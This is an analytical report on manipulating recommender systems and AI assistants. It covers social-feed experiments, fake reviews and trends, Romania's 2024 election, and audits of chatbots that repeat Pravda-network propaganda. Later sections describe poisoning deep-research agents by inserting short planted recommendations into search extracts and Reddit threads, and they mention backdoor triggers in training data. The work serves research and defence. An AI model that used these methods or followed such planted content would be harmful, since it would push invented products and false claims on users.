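A feed can change what people buy without changing their political views. The largest experiments on political opinion took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, run by academics together with the platforms' owner, Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some users saw the newest posts first for three months, instead of the usual ranking. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But the researchers found no significant change in their views on issues, their feelings about the other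 party or their political knowledge.

Two related experiments on Facebook also lasted three months and had about 23,000 participants each. One removed reshared posts, which reduced how much political news people saw and how much they knew about the news, but did not detectably change their opinions. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

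Later experiments on X did find changes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one run without the platform's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving the posts down made ratings more than 2 points warmer, and moving them up made ratings more than 2 points colder.

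*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm shifted some opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable effect.

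### Why the results differ

That asymmetry could explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. On X, too, switching it off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists and that people kept following them after it was off, so their chronological feeds still contained those activists' posts. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2023 result shows that removing the algorithm for three months doesn't undo its influence, not that it never had any.

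The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Switching Facebook feeds to chronological order increased untrustworthy content but reduced incivility, and these two changes could have opposite effects on opinion. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts and asked participants about hostility, which made an effect easier to find. X's algorithm in 2023 promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media, so it pushed in a consistent direction.

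The comparison group on Facebook may also have been unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook took emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its standard feed. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered version of the standard feed.

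The numbers also conflict less than the headlines do. If people's feelings about the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations. That is just below the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so their Facebook study could have missed it. The effect would be small for one person, but a shift of a few percentage points in an opinion could matter in a close election if it reached most voters.

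### From altered feeds to poisoned models

Even with honest information and no fake reviews, 10.5% of people in the shopping experiment chose the worst of five products. A promotion attack can therefore win some buyers just by putting a poor item on their lists. Suppose an attack adds a poor toaster to the lists of 10,000 people, 200 of whom are about to buy a toaster and will each choose from a list of five. If they behave like the people in the experiment, 21 will buy the poor one. Adding fake reviews would raise that to 46. Both numbers are probably too high, because a real shop offers more alternatives and lets people leave without buying.

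The political experiments are harder to apply to poisoning attacks. Someone who reads 200 posts a day sees 9,800 in seven weeks, and the experiments changed the selection or order of a large part of them. A promotion attack usually changes one item in a list for a short time, and nothing in the results suggests that one extra post would measurably shift an opinion. A long campaign with many accounts, like the one suspected in Romania's 2024 presidential election, is closer to the experimental conditions, as would be a backdoor that made a feed favour every post about a certain candidate.

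Poisoning could also have effects that these experiments miss. The researchers changed feeds for scattered individuals, whose friends and local newspapers were unaffected. A poisoned model serves everyone on the platform, so people could also hear the promoted story from friends, and journalists could report it because it seemed popular. The false up-vote on the news site shows that apparent popularity can attract real support.

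Most of the posts in the feed experiments came from ordinary users and publishers, and the experiments mainly measured attitudes. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether readers would believe one invented fact in an otherwise reliable news summary. The fake-review experiment is closer to that situation because it planted specific false information among genuine material, but its participants were choosing headphones, dash-cams and vacuum cleaners. People with strong political views have more reason than shoppers to resist a claim that contradicts those views, and perhaps less reason to check one they like.

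## Cases and measurements from live shopping sites, social feeds and roads

Some researchers have planted false activity on live services, and others have measured manipulation that was already going on. Both kinds of study can show whether false activity gets past a real company's defences, which offline experiments leave out. They rarely show whether a model learned from the false activity or a ranking formula counted it.

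### Tests that researchers ran

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) tested in *Take This Personally* whether an attacker could change what YouTube, Google search and Amazon showed a particular person. All three adapted their results to the person's past activity. If the person visited a web page the attacker controlled, it could make their browser report false views and searches.

The researchers used the attack to promote videos from 100 channels. On new YouTube accounts, a promoted video appeared among the suggestions beside all 114 test videos. A new account has no real history to offset the false one, so they also recruited 22 people who had used YouTube extensively. Fourteen of them (64%) saw at least one promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. Accounts with longer histories tended to be harder to influence, but one with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed a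 promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

These false views changed only one person's history. Another part of the study came closer to poisoning because it changed what YouTube had learned about the videos themselves. The researchers uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After fewer than 70 views of each, YouTube recommended the second video to accounts that had the first in their history.

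On Google, the researchers tried to raise web pages in a person's search results by faking a few recent searches or by changing the person's long-term profile. In the table, an attack counts as a success if a page already in the first ten results rose at all, or if a page from the second or third screen reached the first.

| Starting position | False recent searches | Changed long-term profile |
|---|---|---|
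| First screen | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Second or third screen | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (0.7%) |

The effect of false recent searches ended after four more searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. Changes to the long-term profile lasted longer, but their success rates are somewhat inflated. The researchers tried 25 sets of search words for each page and kept the best, so ordinary changes in Google's rankings may account for some of the successes, although each gain had to last through 20 unrelated searches.

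On Amazon, false views and false searches each put about 78% of 3,200 bestselling products on a new visitor's home page. The rate was only 5% for gift cards, partly because Amazon kept recommending its own gift cards. Less popular products were also harder to promote. Amazon stored the history of views and searches in the visitor's browser, so the attack had no effect on other customers.

The paper does not mention an ethics review or a warning to the companies. Browsers have since become stricter about requests from one website to another. In 2020, for example, Chrome began withholding most cookies from such requests by default, which should block much of this attack.

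Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, targeted lists that every visitor to a page sees, such as "People who viewed this item also viewed" on eBay. They assumed the sites built these lists from counts of joint views, corrected for popularity as in the earlier example of the shop's page. For three weeks, they used a single computer to generate false joint views on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site, they chose 20 items at random to promote and another 20 to demote.

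The average promoted YouTube video appeared in the recommendation lists beside more than 200 other videos, which had already received more than 600,000 views in total. If those views had built up evenly over two years and continued at the same rate, the promoted video would appear about 820 times a day, in a list that many viewers ignore. The researchers recorded the lists but not whether anyone clicked.

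On Yelp, the average promoted restaurant entered the recommendation lists of more than 20 other restaurants, and on LinkedIn a promoted profile gained about 15 places in other people's lists. The attack on eBay succeeded less often than the one on YouTube. eBay did not publish view counts, so the researchers had to estimate which pages were worth attacking. eBay also seemed to give more weight to views from registered users. Demoting an item took more fake views than promoting one, because the attacker had to promote several rivals to push it out of a list.

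Yang and colleagues reported the attacks to the companies and confirmed that their study was exempt from ethics review. They kept the tests small and argued that nobody knew how to get such results without affecting a real recommender. Even so, ordinary users saw the altered lists, and the demoted items included real restaurants and people's profiles.

The results may not apply to today's recommenders. By the time the paper was published, Google had described a neural network for YouTube's personal recommendations, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. Amazon was replacing its view-based lists with purchase-based ones for all but the slowest-selling products. A false purchase costs an attacker more than a false view, but some sellers pay for false purchases anyway.

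### The market in fake Amazon reviews

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. In 2020 they found about 23 of these groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to more than one. Recruits bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back through PayPal. Sellers of about 15% of the products also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

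Amazon therefore recorded a real purchase by a real customer. To avoid detection, sellers also told recruits to find the product by searching for certain words. This would also give Amazon a record of people who searched for those words and then bought the product. A search engine that learns from purchases could treat that record as evidence that the product suits the search.

He and colleagues calculated how many extra genuine sales a fake review must generate to pay for itself. If λ is the seller's margin, the share of the price left after production costs, and Amazon's commission is 8%, the break-even number is

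(1.175 − λ) ÷ (λ − 0.08)

The 1.175 covers the refund, average sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, its margin is 0.4 and the seller needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review to break even. If it costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. If the product that is cheaper to make is also worse, its seller has more reason to buy fake reviews. The formula leaves out the risk that Amazon will punish the seller.

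Poor ratings were not usually why sellers recruited fake reviewers. Their products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw the sellers recruiting, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised the 4.4 average. After recruitment began, new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating in new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

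Ratings fell back within two to four weeks. Sales also fell once recruitment stopped, and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that some buyers felt misled. But the product's position in Amazon's search results had not substantially worsened two months later.

Sellers also tended to cut prices and buy more advertising during these campaigns, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the reviews' effect. Amazon then deleted large numbers of reviews during a short period, which allowed a better comparison. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before the deletions behaved much like other sellers who recruited reviewers, but did not get the same boost in reviews. He and colleagues compared the two groups and concluded that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales.

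Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews of these products. The deletions seemed well targeted, but they came more than 100 days late on average, and half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. Any model that Amazon trained in the meantime could have learned from the fake reviews. The researchers could see only the search positions, so they could not tell whether these came from a model trained on the reviews or from a formula based on the extra stars and sales.

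The data come from 2019 and 2020, and the rules have since become stricter. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that explicitly bans buying and selling fake reviews.

### Fabricated trends on Turkish Twitter

Twitter, now X, lists topics that have suddenly become popular. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2021), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues studied a business that sold places on the Turkish list. Hundreds of accounts posted a client's slogan among random dictionary words and deleted the posts within minutes. Twitter's system counted the posts without checking whether they still existed. In about 71% of the cases for which the researchers had exact times, the accounts had deleted every post before the slogan reached the list.

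The researchers used a 1% sample of all tweets, which included deletion notices. They classified a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted posts of this kind, or roughly 400 in the full data, and if more than 45% of all such posts about the trend had been deleted. On 851 trends they had labelled by hand, this rule produced no false positives and missed about 1% of the fakes.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, more than 108,000 accounts pushed over 19,000 different keywords. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47.5% of Turkey's top five on an average day and 26.7% of its top ten. They also made up nearly 20% of the worldwide top ten. Over the whole four years, they made up only 6.6% of Turkey's top 50, because the attackers aimed for the top of the list.

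Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose passwords the attackers had obtained. To confirm this, the researchers gave a decoy account's password to a service that promised free followers. Over six months, the decoy posted and deleted 563 of these tweets. A detector that looks for fake accounts could easily miss a hijacked one, since its owner may still be using it normally.

Not every slogan on the list drew a response. Only the attackers' accounts posted about one that advertised a café, while another, which meant "Syrians get out", caused a wide public controversy. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023), reports that at least five academic studies attributed the second trend to genuine users because the posts that started it had disappeared.

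As far as outsiders can tell, these attacks exploited a counting rule without corrupting a trained model. They could still affect later models, because real people's replies to a fake trend would stay in the data after the company removed the fake accounts.

Elmas and colleagues warned Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020, but the attacks continued into 2023. By then Elmas had identified 212,000 accounts involved. Twitter had removed or locked large numbers of them at least six times, but the attackers quickly replaced them, often with accounts created years earlier. In February 2023, about 200 accounts were enough to make a slogan about Elon Musk the top trend in Turkey and eighth worldwide. Twitter would probably have hindered the attacks more by ignoring deleted posts when it calculated trends than it did by removing accounts.

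### The Romanian presidential election of 2024

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and his videos had spread widely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis published intelligence reports about the campaign. On 6 December, the court annulled the entire election, two days before the run-off and after some Romanians abroad had already voted. It cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, which it said had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

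Romania's domestic intelligence service said that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. The service also said that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The foreign intelligence service described Romania as a target of Russian hybrid operations, but the published documents gave little direct evidence that Russia had run these accounts.

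Who ran the campaign remains disputed. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced payments for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, but many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. Russia denied interfering, and Georgescu denied wrongdoing. Romanian prosecutors charged him in 2025 over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and also described a Russian influence operation.

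The size of the network is disputed too. TikTok removed several networks of fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu. But in February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published documents in which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts linked to his campaign. These Republicans are critics of EU platform regulation, but the statement is from TikTok, which had an interest in minimising the problem because it was under investigation.

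Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes and the third-placed candidate about 1.77 million. If the voters it won over would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have had to win him about 350,000 votes to put him in the run-off, which is one in six of his votes, or 3.8% of all valid votes. If they would otherwise have voted for the third-placed candidate, half as many would have been enough. The X experiment in the previous section shifted some opinions by a few percentage points, but it did not measure votes. Georgescu also drew support from anger at the established parties.

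In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also noted that it is difficult to prove that online campaigning changed a result.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 34 of the act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The proceedings cover TikTok's recommender and its handling of paid political content, and were still open in January 2026. The Commission can find a breach if it shows that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk properly, without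 establishing who ran the campaign or whether it changed how people voted.

### When false engagement becomes poisoning

Even proof of a large fake network would not show that anyone had poisoned TikTok's recommender. Fake likes poison a recommender only if they change a model that the platform later trains. They may instead just raise a video's score, as false posts did for topics in Turkey's trends. The video spreads either way, so the two look the same from outside the platform.

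TikTok could retrain a copy of its model without the suspicious activity, but it would need the original training records and a fairly accurate list of the fake accounts. The test would also miss the effect of any genuine views that the fake accounts had attracted.

Payments to influencers are even harder to classify. The influencers and the people who like their videos are real. Hidden payments may break election law, but the training data would still accurately record what people watched.

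### Driving faults that reach a whole fleet

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a driving model in use on the road. The known attacks on production cars manipulated the input to models that hadn't been poisoned. In 2019, for example, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane.

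Outsiders have fewer ways to supply training data to a car company than to a shopping site, which may be one reason for the lack of cases. Another may be that engineers who find wrongly labelled images correct them without learning whether anyone planted them.

Software recalls show how far a poisoned model could reach. In December 2023, two robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and both cars mispredicted its path. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 vehicles. In December 2025, it recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. Neither case was an attack, but a poisoned model would likewise affect every car running the same software.

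A large fleet also exposes common faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 10,000 hours of driving. A single car driven ten hours a day would do this about once in three years, while a fleet of 3,000 such cars would do it three times a day, so engineers would probably notice quickly. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in normal traffic could stay hidden however many hours the fleet drives.

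The school-bus case also shows that an update may not fix a fault the first time. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo changed the software. Cameras on the buses recorded whether the cars stopped, but a company repairing a backdoor may not know which situations to test.

### False traffic reports

Navigation services are easier for outsiders to manipulate because they rely on reports from the public. In 2014, two students at the Technion in Israel used simulated phones to make Waze show a traffic jam that did not exist. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets as congested. Residents have also tried to keep traffic off their streets. *The Washington Post* reported in 2016 that a man in Maryland had repeatedly sent Waze false reports of accidents and other hazards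 until the service stopped accepting them.

These false reports changed the current traffic map, so the effect was closer to a false search result than to a poisoned model. They could poison a model if the service also used them to learn how busy a street usually is. One afternoon with a cart would probably have little effect on an estimate based on months of ordinary data, but repeated false reports about a quiet street might change it.

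The demonstrations also leave the effect on traffic unknown. Weckert showed that the map changed but did not count how many drivers took another route.

### What companies say about attacks

Researchers can also look for cases that never became public by surveying practitioners. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations. Interviewees most often named data poisoning as the attack that would affect them. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews measured concern and preparation, not how often attacks happened.

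Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and asked about actual attacks. A few of them reported attacks on machine-learning systems in use. These answers cannot give a reliable rate, because companies may not recognise poisoning, employees may not be free to talk about it, and people who answer a security survey may be unusually interested in the subject.

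In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how their companies use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions in research on attacks. All the types of attack studied could apply to real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they normally would. This supports the caution about offline experiments in which the attacker knows all the genuine records. It does not show that attacks are rare, since an employee or a labelling contractor may have access that an outsider lacks.

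### Which cases the law brings to light

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not yet apply, but it will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, this will include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Developers of systems that keep learning in use will also have to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become future inputs.

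Even when they do, they will cover little of what this section describes. The act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary shopping recommenders or news feeds. Cars fall mainly under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, and the EU must take the act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. Article 15 does not require a company to announce an attack. A separate article requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a company that found poisoned data before anyone was hurt would often not have to report it.

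The Digital Services Act requires large social platforms to publish risk assessments, but lets them remove confidential information. The act also lets approved researchers request internal data. This could help them test whether fake engagement changed a recommender, if the platform still has the records.

The main cybersecurity rule for vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers, and must monitor for attacks. It must report the results at least once a year, including relevant information about new attacks, to the authority that approved the vehicle or to that authority's technical service. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to publish these reports. The United States does not apply the regulation, but its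 safety regulators publish recalls. A poisoned driving model could therefore become public through a US software recall while the explanation stayed in a confidential report in Europe.

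## Audits of AI assistants that recommend products and report news

Few people outside OpenAI and Google can inspect the data used to train ChatGPT or Gemini, but anyone can question these assistants and score the answers. In an audit, auditors put a fixed set of questions to several assistants and score each answer by the same rule. This measures what assistants tell people, but it usually can't show where a false answer came from.

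### How the questions drive the result

The best-known audits come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network in 33% of answers. According to The Decoder, the tools identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. These percentages fit 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450. Leaving out the 82 unclear answers would raise the share that repeated false claims to 41%.

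NewsGuard usually asks about each false story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the story is true, and as a request from someone who wants help spreading it. Testing ten tools on 15 stories this way produces 450 answers. The third kind of request tests whether an assistant will help a propagandist, and few readers want that kind of help. If the tools repeated the story in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 20% of answers to leading questions and 70% of answers to propagandists, the average would be 33%, but a reader who asked a neutral question would get the false story only 10% of the time.

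NewsGuard had found a similar rate in 2024. That audit used nearly 600 prompts based on 19 false stories, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*. In both audits, NewsGuard asked only about stories it already knew to be false, so the results are weak evidence of how often assistants get the news wrong in general.

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It used 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages and with deliberately varied wording. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and about a quarter of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The institute counted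 these citations even when the answer did not endorse them, so its figures are not comparable with NewsGuard's.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The false stories in NewsGuard's 2025 audit came from the Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that only copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

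The network published so much for so few readers that the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected it of writing for AI systems. The group's researchers call this "LLM grooming" and describe it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* as a way to corrupt language models from within. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His speech is evidence of what he hoped for, but it doesn't show that the approach worked.

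In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The researchers used three kinds of questions. Some asked about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Others came from NewsGuard, and the rest closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

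| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Matched to an obscure Pravda story | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, and all 28 were responses to the same four questions. An audit of Copilot would have found Pravda citations in 28 of 32 answers (88%) if it had used only those four questions, and in none if it had used only the well-known claims.

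Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations result from "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. If the Pravda story is the only detailed page about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, an assistant that searches for the laboratory will find that page. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repetitions when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so the last criticism must concern how it sorted individual answers, which outsiders can't check without seeing those answers.

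The low rate also depends on the choice of questions. Repeated answers to the same question were usually alike, so 416 answers to 13 questions are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be. One more question to which all four chatbots always gave the false answer would have raised the share of false answers from 5% to 12%. The version of the chatbot mattered too. In a smaller UK comparison, Grok-2 supported no false claims, while its successor, Grok-3, supported them in 10% of answers.

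In an informal check published in November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney reported that ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false stories NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers. By then the stories had been public for months and fact-checkers had written about them, so reliable information was less scarce.

Deliberate manipulation can also work through data voids. Lawfare describes how a false story that spreads across many fringe sites can fill a void, leading AI systems to reinforce the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create or exploit a void on purpose. They doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, including stories that Western media cover widely. But a propagandist who publishes millions of articles may still fill some voids unintentionally.

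### What would show that the text entered training

Neither audit can separate the effects of training data from those of material the chatbots looked up. Alyukov and colleagues left web search on, as an ordinary user would, and did not control when each chatbot used it. They also asked every chatbot to list its sources, which may have made searches more likely. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests look-up, whereas The Decoder described the same tactic as manipulating training data.

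A lack of citations to Pravda is weak evidence against grooming, because a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini never cited Pravda in the April 2025 test, yet it supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which made up 14 of the 21 such cases across all the chatbots. Those answers could have come from training, other web pages or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing less likely, since several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same questions.

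Auditors could start by turning off web search. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training, though not necessarily from Pravda. The Pravda network copies its stories, so the model may have learned the claim from the Russian state media that published it first. Better evidence that it came from Pravda would be a detail found only in the Pravda version, such as a mistranslated name, that is repeated by models trained after publication but not by earlier ones.

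For open models whose developers publish the training data, researchers can search that data for the Pravda articles. Finding them would prove that the articles were in the training data, but not that they changed any of the model's answers. Showing an effect on answers would require training matching models with and without the articles, as Tian and Rizoiu did with the bushfire posts. For the largest commercial models, only the developer could do this.

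An outside researcher could still test whether new web pages in general influence a model's training. The researcher would invent 200 harmless statements, write two versions of each, publish one chosen by coin toss, and keep the other secret. When a new model came out, the researcher would turn off web search and check which version of each statement the model assigns the higher probability to. If the pages had no influence, this would be the published version for about 100 statements, and rarely for more than 114. A count of 130 would mean that the published pages had almost certainly influenced the training.

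In 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* again confused publishing text with training a model on it. It describes a website that posed as a US think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. The advertising firm that created the site received nearly a million dollars of Israeli government money through subcontracts, reportedly to make chatbots favour pro-Israel arguments. The column warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, but it reports no test of whether this happened or of any chatbot's answers. Unlike the rare trigger in the 250-document study, arguments about Israel would compete with an enormous amount of other writing.

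### An invented hot-dog contest

BBC reporter Thomas Germain's page about hot-dog eating is an almost pure example of a data void. *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, published by Gizmodo, notes that Google recorded practically no searches on the subject, so his page had no competition. Google's tools and ChatGPT repeated its false ranking within 24 hours, probably too soon for the models to have been retrained. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may just have been slower to find the page.

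In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a similar page about traffic police and hula hoops. The interviewer searched for the subject as they talked, and Google's AI summary repeated Germain's claims about invented officers and their achievements.

Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published her own page claiming the hot-dog title, but the assistant she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. This fits the data-void explanation, since her page faced competition that his originally did not.

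When Gizmodo asked later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT at first listed hypothetical champions, but after further questions it attributed the claim to a misleading or humorous source. It linked to Germain's page and to coverage of the experiment. The correction may therefore have worked only for this claim, because journalists had written about it. An assistant would have no such coverage to draw on for a false ranking of retirement accounts that no journalist had investigated.

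### Short posts in search results

Germain tested a handful of claims on the live web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran a much larger test at Cornell without publishing anything false. They studied deep-research agents, assistants that run many web searches and combine the results in a report with citations. Their 176 questions, in 11 groups, covered subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

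Agents often returned to the same few pages. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each of three open-source agents found at least one page of user-written content, such as a Reddit thread, for more than one question. A false comment on such a page could therefore affect answers to many differently worded questions.

To test this, the researchers intercepted the search results on their own computers. Whenever a chosen page came up, they edited the search engine's short extract from it, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. The agents then wrote their reports as usual.

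| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the invented item | Report named it when the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Across all runs, the invented item appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. The paper's abstract gives the higher figures from the last column, 38% to 51%, which count only runs in which the altered page came up.

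Thirteen words make up about a third of a typical altered extract, so it is not surprising that agents noticed them. But the invented item still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports when the agents read entire Reddit threads. In that test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of as many as three threads per group, and the added text made up less than 4% of all the text the agents retrieved.

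The results also varied by subject. When STORM retrieved the altered page, it named an invented roadside-assistance company every time but never an invented cryptocurrency. It never retrieved the chosen pages for questions about weight-loss supplements. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements and other substances, many of them unapproved, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

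These figures are probably higher than an outsider could achieve with one comment, because the researchers chose the pages from records of each agent's searches on the same questions. They also assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and that the search engine would show it. If moderators left up half of such comments and the search engine showed half of those, STORM's rate would fall from 37% to about 9%. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. But the researchers always put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to overlook it.

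The commercial agents differed greatly in how much they cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, while OpenAI's Deep Research cited only three in all 176 reports, though it may have read others without citing them. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either product, because that would have required posting false text on the live web. Their experiment therefore does not fully support 404 Media's headline, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

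Some companies nevertheless manipulate Reddit. Moderators of a biohacking forum there told 404 Media that they had banned discussion of peptides because companies selling them had posted so much disguised promotion. Reddit replied that it has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and will ask accounts it suspects are automated to verify that a human runs them.

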